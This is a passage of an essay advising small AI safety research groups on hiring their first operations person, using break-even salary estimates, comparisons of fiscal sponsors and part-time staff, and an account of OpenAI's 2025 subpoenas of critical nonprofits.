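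The fourth premise holds even for a well-run hiring round. Kairos' *Head of Operations / Founding Generalist* (2025), an advertisement for its third employee, listed a deadline of April 4 and a preferred start date between late April and early June. Candidates went through a short call, a paid task, an interview with both founders and a paid trial of up to a week. A founder who also has to write the job description and wait out a candidate's notice period should probably allow three or four months. Reading 200 applications at five minutes each would also take her about 17 hours.

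An operations specialist writing about first-year mistakes argues most directly for hiring early. Once a group has more than two people, someone has to track who is doing what and by when, and that is usually the founder. The founder then hires for visible gaps, perhaps adding another engineer, when someone to run the organization would free more of the founder's time. The specialist gives no examples from AI safety to support this.

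Robinson gives an example from EV, though EV was far larger than a new research group. In early 2023 one member of EV's crisis team left during a quiet spell, believing the work was nearly over, and several new problems arrived almost immediately. Robinson concluded that EV should have hired more people and built in spare capacity, ideally before the crisis. 80,000 Hours argues more generally that good managers and operations staff multiply the output of everyone around them. In two surveys, one by 80,000 Hours and one by a grantmaker, AI safety organizations said senior management and operations jobs were the hardest to fill.

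80,000 Hours also advises people who want operations jobs, and the specialist does this work for a living. None of the three describes a small research group that hired an operations person early and measured the result.

### A break-even example

All the figures in this example are assumptions. Suppose each researcher costs $150,000 a year and loses 8 of her 40 weekly hours to administration. An operations hire costs $110,000 and recovers 70% of the lost time, which gives each researcher back 5.6 hours a week. At the researcher's own cost, those hours are worth $21,000 a year:

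$150,000 × 8/40 × 0.7 = $21,000

Dividing $110,000 by $21,000 gives 5.2, so the hire pays for itself once the group has six researchers. But a funder presumably supports the research because it is worth more than it costs. If an hour of research is worth twice its cost, three researchers are enough.

The answer changes a lot with the number of hours lost.

| Hours each researcher loses per week | Researchers needed if research is worth its cost | Researchers needed if it is worth twice its cost |
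|---|---|---|
| 4 | 11 | 6 |
| 8 | 6 | 3 |
| 12 | 4 | 2 |

The 12 hours that American academics report may not apply to a small nonprofit. A founder can get a better figure by asking everyone to write down their administrative hours for two or three weeks.

The salary matters less. Kairos offered $80,000–130,000 plus a 10% pension contribution. With payroll tax, the total is $94,000–153,000 before health insurance, so the break-even point is five to eight researchers.

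The example also divides the administrative work evenly. Suppose instead that the founder loses 20 hours a week and her three researchers lose one hour each. Valued at cost, the time a hire would recover is worth about $60,000 a year, which does not justify a full-time salary. If the founder's hours are worth twice their cost, the total rises to about $113,000, just enough to pay for the hire. A group of four therefore has a reasonable case for hiring if its founder is also its best researcher, but a poor one if she would have spent the time on management anyway.

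A fiscal sponsor may be cheaper than a hire. Six researchers at $150,000 each make a budget of $900,000, and a 7% fee, the rate at SparkWell and roughly the rate at Convergence Analysis, comes to $63,000. To be worth its fee, the sponsor would have to relieve the researchers of 35% of the lost hours, compared with 61% for the hire. It also provides charitable status and usually bookkeeping and insurance, which a group with its own operations person has to pay for separately. But at Rethink Priorities' 14%, the fee would be $126,000, more than the hire's $110,000. Even a 7% fee exceeds the cost of the hire once the budget reaches about $1.6 million, or ten to eleven researchers.

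The calculation leaves out the time the founder spends recruiting and managing the hire, and the mistakes a competent person would prevent, which could matter more than all the recovered hours. Nobody knows how often early hires prevent such mistakes, so a founder should be suspicious of any calculation that depends on preventing them.

### Reasons to wait

A young group may have only a year's money. Four people at $150,000 each spend $50,000 a month, so $600,000 lasts them 12 months. With an operations hire it lasts a little over ten. On the same assumptions, the group would do about 6,600 hours of research either way, but with the hire it would finish nearly two months sooner. (This comes out better for the hire than the break-even figure of six because each $150,000 salary buys only 32 hours of research a week, so an hour of research costs more than an hour of salary.)

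If another grant is likely, finishing sooner helps because the group can show results earlier. If the next grant is doubtful, the two months may matter more, since funders can take that long to decide. A group with a single short grant should probably wait or hire someone part-time, and it should tell candidates how long the money will last.

There may also be too little work for a full-time job. If three researchers each get back 5.6 hours a week, they save only about 17 hours in total. Kairos dealt with this by making the job broad. Its third employee was to run programs, recruit participants, organize events and build systems, and Kairos planned to let the role change with the person's interests as the organization grew. A group of four that does only research has fewer programs and events for a new hire to run. It can add recruiting, grant reports and visa deadlines to the job, but a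 broad job is harder to fill, because a good accountant may not want to run a hiring round and may not be good at it.

Outsourcing solves part of this problem, especially for payroll and taxes. Someone inside the group still has to send the outside firms receipts, answer their questions, notice their mistakes and know which work they don't cover. A payroll company will not ask whether a contractor has assigned her copyright, and a bookkeeper may never see the agreement with an AI company that limits who can use its model. With good outside firms, a group can put off its first full-time operations hire until it has perhaps eight or ten people, but one person inside should be responsible for administration from the start, with hours set aside for it.

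Researchers may reasonably worry that an operations person will create work for them, since someone with too little to do can fill the time by writing policies. Robinson thinks some theoretical risks are not worth preparing for, as long as the organization makes that choice deliberately. A founder can guard against unnecessary work by judging the new hire on the hours researchers get back and by asking what each new form is meant to prevent. The founder might reasonably want a rule for who approves large payments but none for ordering books.

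### Whether AI tools change the answer

AI models can now do much of the routine operations work. 80,000 Hours describes today's models as autonomous agents capable of expert-level software engineering. Such an agent can also sort transactions, reconcile a bank statement and draft a contractor agreement. Researchers at a safety group are better placed than most employers to set one up.

If such tools cut the lost time from eight hours a week to four, the group needs 11 researchers instead of six for an operations hire to break even. But the tools also make researchers more productive. If an hour of research becomes worth twice as much, the break-even point returns to six. Which effect is larger will vary between groups, and there is little evidence yet on how much of a small charity's administration an agent can handle unsupervised.

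The job market offers some indirect evidence. Safety groups presumably use AI tools heavily, yet in April 2026 Kairos and Constellation still called generalists the field's biggest talent gap. Kairos, which has since raised $50 million, cites the field's talent gaps as one reason for expanding. The shortage is mostly of people who can plan, recruit and manage, which is consistent with software taking over bookkeeping first. Employers also want staff who can use AI tools. One operations job at Kairos, advertised at $90,000–160,000, includes automating repetitive work so that the team can concentrate on tasks that need judgment.

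AI has made hiring harder. Participants in the interview study reported that applicants can now produce written applications with so little effort that employers learn little from the number or quality of applications. A founder who waits for better tools may therefore find recruiting slower when she needs someone.

Some of the work will stay with a person for legal reasons. If an AI agent forgets a payroll tax deposit, the IRS will pursue the people who controlled the money. An agent can draft an employment contract for Bengaluru in a minute, but somebody has to know that it needs to state how long the copyright assignment lasts, or at least know to ask. A founder with no administrative experience will struggle to check the draft, so for now these tools are probably most useful to someone who already knows the work.

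### Experience or knowledge of the field

Robinson says that EV, like other organizations in effective altruism, undervalued professional experience, but he thinks how much experience matters depends on the job. Someone who chooses between charitable causes needs to share the organization's values. Accounting has established methods, and a clever generalist who tries to work them out from first principles will do worse than an accountant. Law falls in between, because legal advice affects what an organization can say and do. Robinson would hire an in-house lawyer who is a strong generalist and understands the mission, then choose outside lawyers mainly for their expertise.

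A colleague who agreed with him, and had wanted EV to hire more outside experts, tried to support the case by listing EV's major problems in a spreadsheet and noting whether experts from outside effective altruism had helped with each. To the colleague's dismay, the outsiders had done better than insiders in some cases and worse in about as many others. A second person who knew EV's problems did a similar exercise and also got mixed results, with stark examples on both sides.

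One reader objected that EV may have brought in many of these experts after the trouble had started. An expert who inherits a system built by insiders has to work within it, so a poor result may be weak evidence of what the same person would have done from the beginning. This is a good objection, and it is directly relevant to an early hire, who would build the system herself. The spreadsheet is not public, so outsiders can't check how often the objection applies. Robinson replied that EV had leaned too far toward shared values at the margin, but that those values mattered most in some cases.

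Kairos and Constellation favor hiring professionals for hard operations and insiders for soft operations, but Kairos's own job advertisements don't follow this closely. For the 2025 job, which was mostly soft operations, Kairos wanted strong operations experience and treated an understanding of AI risk as a bonus. In *Head of Operations*, an undated advertisement for someone to keep the organization "compliant, solvent, and able to move fast", Kairos wanted a person who cared about AI going well and was comfortable in the AI safety community. Experience leading nonprofit operations or finance was optional. Both jobs combined the two kinds of work, as most first operations jobs do, so the distinction is more useful for deciding what to outsource than for choosing the first employee.

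The interviewees also disagreed about what matters most in a hire. Some put commitment to the mission first, because a new hire can learn about AI safety but will not easily learn to care about it. Others put competence first, since anyone willing to accept the field's salaries has already shown some commitment. One participant thought a strong project manager who knew nothing about research would struggle as a research manager, while another thought such a person could learn enough in weeks. The participant with the most hiring experience had found that the best sign of a good operations hire was previous work at a nonprofit, where people get used to grant cycles and compliance. Nonprofits seem a sensible place for a founder to look, although this is one person's judgment.

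One organization in the study hired a senior professional with no AI safety experience to deal with outside institutions, who learned the basics in weeks and greatly improved the organization's efficiency. 80,000 Hours quotes one of its experts with the opposite preference, who would give up several years of management experience for someone who could stand in for the organization's leaders on questions such as how to budget if very advanced AI might arrive soon. These are different jobs, and a group of four needs someone to file its tax return on time but rarely needs a deputy for its founder on strategy.

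A founder willing to teach a newcomer about AI safety will have more candidates. In *New talent is coming to AI safety. What happens next*, 13 people with an average of 15 years' experience described entering the field as the most complicated career change they had made. Some of the difficulty comes from employers rejecting applicants who lack knowledge that the job may not require. According to 80,000 Hours, well-defined work such as building human resources or IT systems requires less knowledge of the field.

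The founder can also test candidates. Most interviewees relied on work tests for operations jobs, whatever they thought about commitment. For example, the founder might give a candidate three invoices, a restricted grant and a late payment, and ask which bills to pay first. An experienced candidate should notice that the grant may not cover all three. The test will show less about how she would handle a disagreement with a funder, so references still matter.

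### Cofounder, employee or part-time specialist

The founder can also look for someone to run operations before the organization exists. *AI safety undervalues founders* argues that the field gives researchers too much status compared with people who build organizations. Its writer, a founder who helps run the training program MATS, later suggested pairing a strong operations person with a strong technical one. A researcher who mentors at MATS was willing to accept this if one of the founders had real expertise in AI safety, and struggled to think of a successful organization without such a founder.

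One participant in that discussion described Apollo's chief operating officer, Chris Akin, as highly experienced and noted that he joined shortly after the organization started. Another noted that Akin's LinkedIn page showed no earlier work in AI safety. Apollo's smooth early growth is encouraging for organizations that want to pair researchers with an experienced outsider, but Apollo also had a sponsor and founders who knew the field well.

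The table compares the three options for a group of about four people, using the same assumed costs.

| | Operations cofounder | First employee | Part-time specialist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly cost | $150,000 at a researcher's pay | $110,000 | $55,000 for 20 hours a week |
| What the person can take over | Administration, hiring and much of the fundraising | Administration, hiring rounds and events | Accounts, contracts and policies |
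| Authority | Can refuse a payment or argue with the founder as an equal | Depends on the founder's support | Mostly advises |
| Main risk | A dispute between founders can stop the work | Few qualified applicants | Busy elsewhere when something urgent happens |

An operations cofounder is hard to justify by the researcher hours saved alone, because the organization starts with so few researchers. Fundraising is a better argument, because funders who want to talk to the people in charge may accept a cofounder but not an employee. A cofounder can also stop a researcher from spending a grant before it arrives, which an employee in her first month might find difficult. But a founder should not choose a cofounder mainly to get the accounts done. The two will have to agree on strategy for years, and if they fall out, a cofounder with a board seat is much harder to remove than an employee.

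A part-time specialist suits the first few months, when much of the work is setting things up. The specialist who wrote about first-year mistakes did this as part-time chief operating officer at a nonprofit fund, writing its data protection and anti-money-laundering policies and preparing papers for its board. Without these documents the fund could not legally have taken money or hired anyone, though nobody noticed the work. At $55,000, a half-time person pays for herself once there are three researchers, even if an hour of research is worth only what it costs. The researchers would get back 17 hours a week, which is about as much work as she could handle. Finding someone good who wants 20 hours a week may be difficult. Kairos was open to part-time work only for "particularly good candidates".

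Most groups of three or four would probably do best to start with a sponsor or outside firms, then add a part-time specialist, and begin recruiting a full-time person when they expect to reach six people within a few months. A group should act sooner if it is about to leave its sponsor, hire several people from abroad or do work that powerful organizations will dislike.

### The OpenAI subpoenas

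In 2025 OpenAI subpoenaed several small nonprofits that had criticized it. A subpoena is a legal demand for documents or testimony, and people outside a lawsuit can receive one. These came from OpenAI's dispute with Elon Musk, a cofounder who had sued it over its move away from nonprofit control. Landymore reports in *OpenAI Representatives Are Going to Critics’ Houses With Threats and Demands* that NBC News counted at least seven nonprofits that had received them by October.

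OpenAI subpoenaed Encode, an AI policy group with three full-time employees, and its general counsel, Nathan Calvin. *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California’s AI safety law* (Goldman, 2025) reports that a sheriff's deputy served Calvin in August as he and his wife were sitting down to dinner. Encode had filed a brief supporting some of Musk's arguments and had worked on SB 53, a California law that requires AI developers to publish safety information. OpenAI asked for Calvin's private communications about the bill while it was still before the legislature. Calvin called this intimidation and said Musk did not fund Encode.

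The Midas Project, a watchdog group, received a nearly identical demand, as did its founder, Tyler Johnston, at his home in Oklahoma. Johnston said OpenAI in effect wanted a list of every journalist, congressional office, partner organization and former employee the group had spoken to about OpenAI's restructuring. He said he would have answered if the company had simply asked whether Musk funded him.

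OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, rejected this account. He wrote that subpoenas are a normal way to gather information in a lawsuit, and that Encode's support for Musk and its incompletely disclosed funding raised legitimate questions about whether it was working with a competitor. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas*, he also called delivery by a sheriff standard, said OpenAI was not suing Encode or Calvin, and denied that the company had opposed SB 53. The Decoder's *OpenAI alleges advocacy groups may be funded by competitors worth billions* reports that an OpenAI attorney, Ann O'Leary, said the company wanted to know whether these groups' backers held shares in its competitors.

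Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, wrote in a personal capacity that "this doesn't seem great". According to *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI*, the court said in August that, after seeing the scope of OpenAI's requests, it was reconsidering its decision to let the company gather evidence on some of these subjects. Faegre Drinker's *OpenAI Trial, Colorado Litigation, and Other AI Developments* (2026) reports that the case went to trial in April 2026.

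Legal preparation could have made the subpoenas easier to respond to, but it would not have stopped them, since OpenAI chose the recipients for what they had said and whom it suspected of funding them. In federal court, someone who receives a subpoena for documents generally has 14 days to object in writing, or less if the documents are due sooner. Encode, which already had a lawyer on staff, replied that it would hand over nothing because Musk did not fund it, and by October 10 it had heard nothing more. The Midas Project had also avoided handing over everything OpenAI had asked for, at least temporarily, so having an in-house lawyer may have affected the stress more than the outcome. Calvin, Encode's lawyer, called it the most stressful period of his professional life.

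Insurance is the clearest case for acting early. Johnston tried to buy legal cover after the subpoena, and every insurer refused. At least one cited the dispute between OpenAI and Musk. He said the episode had made his group effectively uninsurable, and that this was another way of limiting what it could say. Insurers are reluctant to cover a group already in a well-known legal fight, so the time to buy was before the Midas Project drew OpenAI's attention. Even an earlier policy might not have protected him, because policies differ on whether a subpoena in someone else's lawsuit counts as a claim, and an insurer can decline to renew at the end of the year. A founder whose group criticizes powerful companies should ask about both before choosing a policy.

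Orderly records would also have helped. If staff keep work messages out of their personal accounts, the group can search those messages quickly and expose less of its staff's private lives. It can also routinely delete old messages, but it has to stop deleting relevant ones once it expects a lawsuit or receives a subpoena. An up-to-date list of donors would let it answer a question about funding in an afternoon, if it chose to. Robinson recommends getting simple advice on legal privilege before a crisis, so that staff know which messages an opponent could read.

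An operations person could do most of this in a few weeks, with an hour or two of a lawyer's time. A full-time lawyer makes sense for a group like Encode, which helps write laws and files briefs in court, but would have too little to do at a four-person group that studies the inside of neural networks. Such a group is unlikely to receive a subpoena like this one, though a group that publishes unflattering tests of a company's models is more likely to. If the group is part of a comprehensive sponsor, the subpoena may well go to the sponsor, whose lawyers will decide how to answer it.
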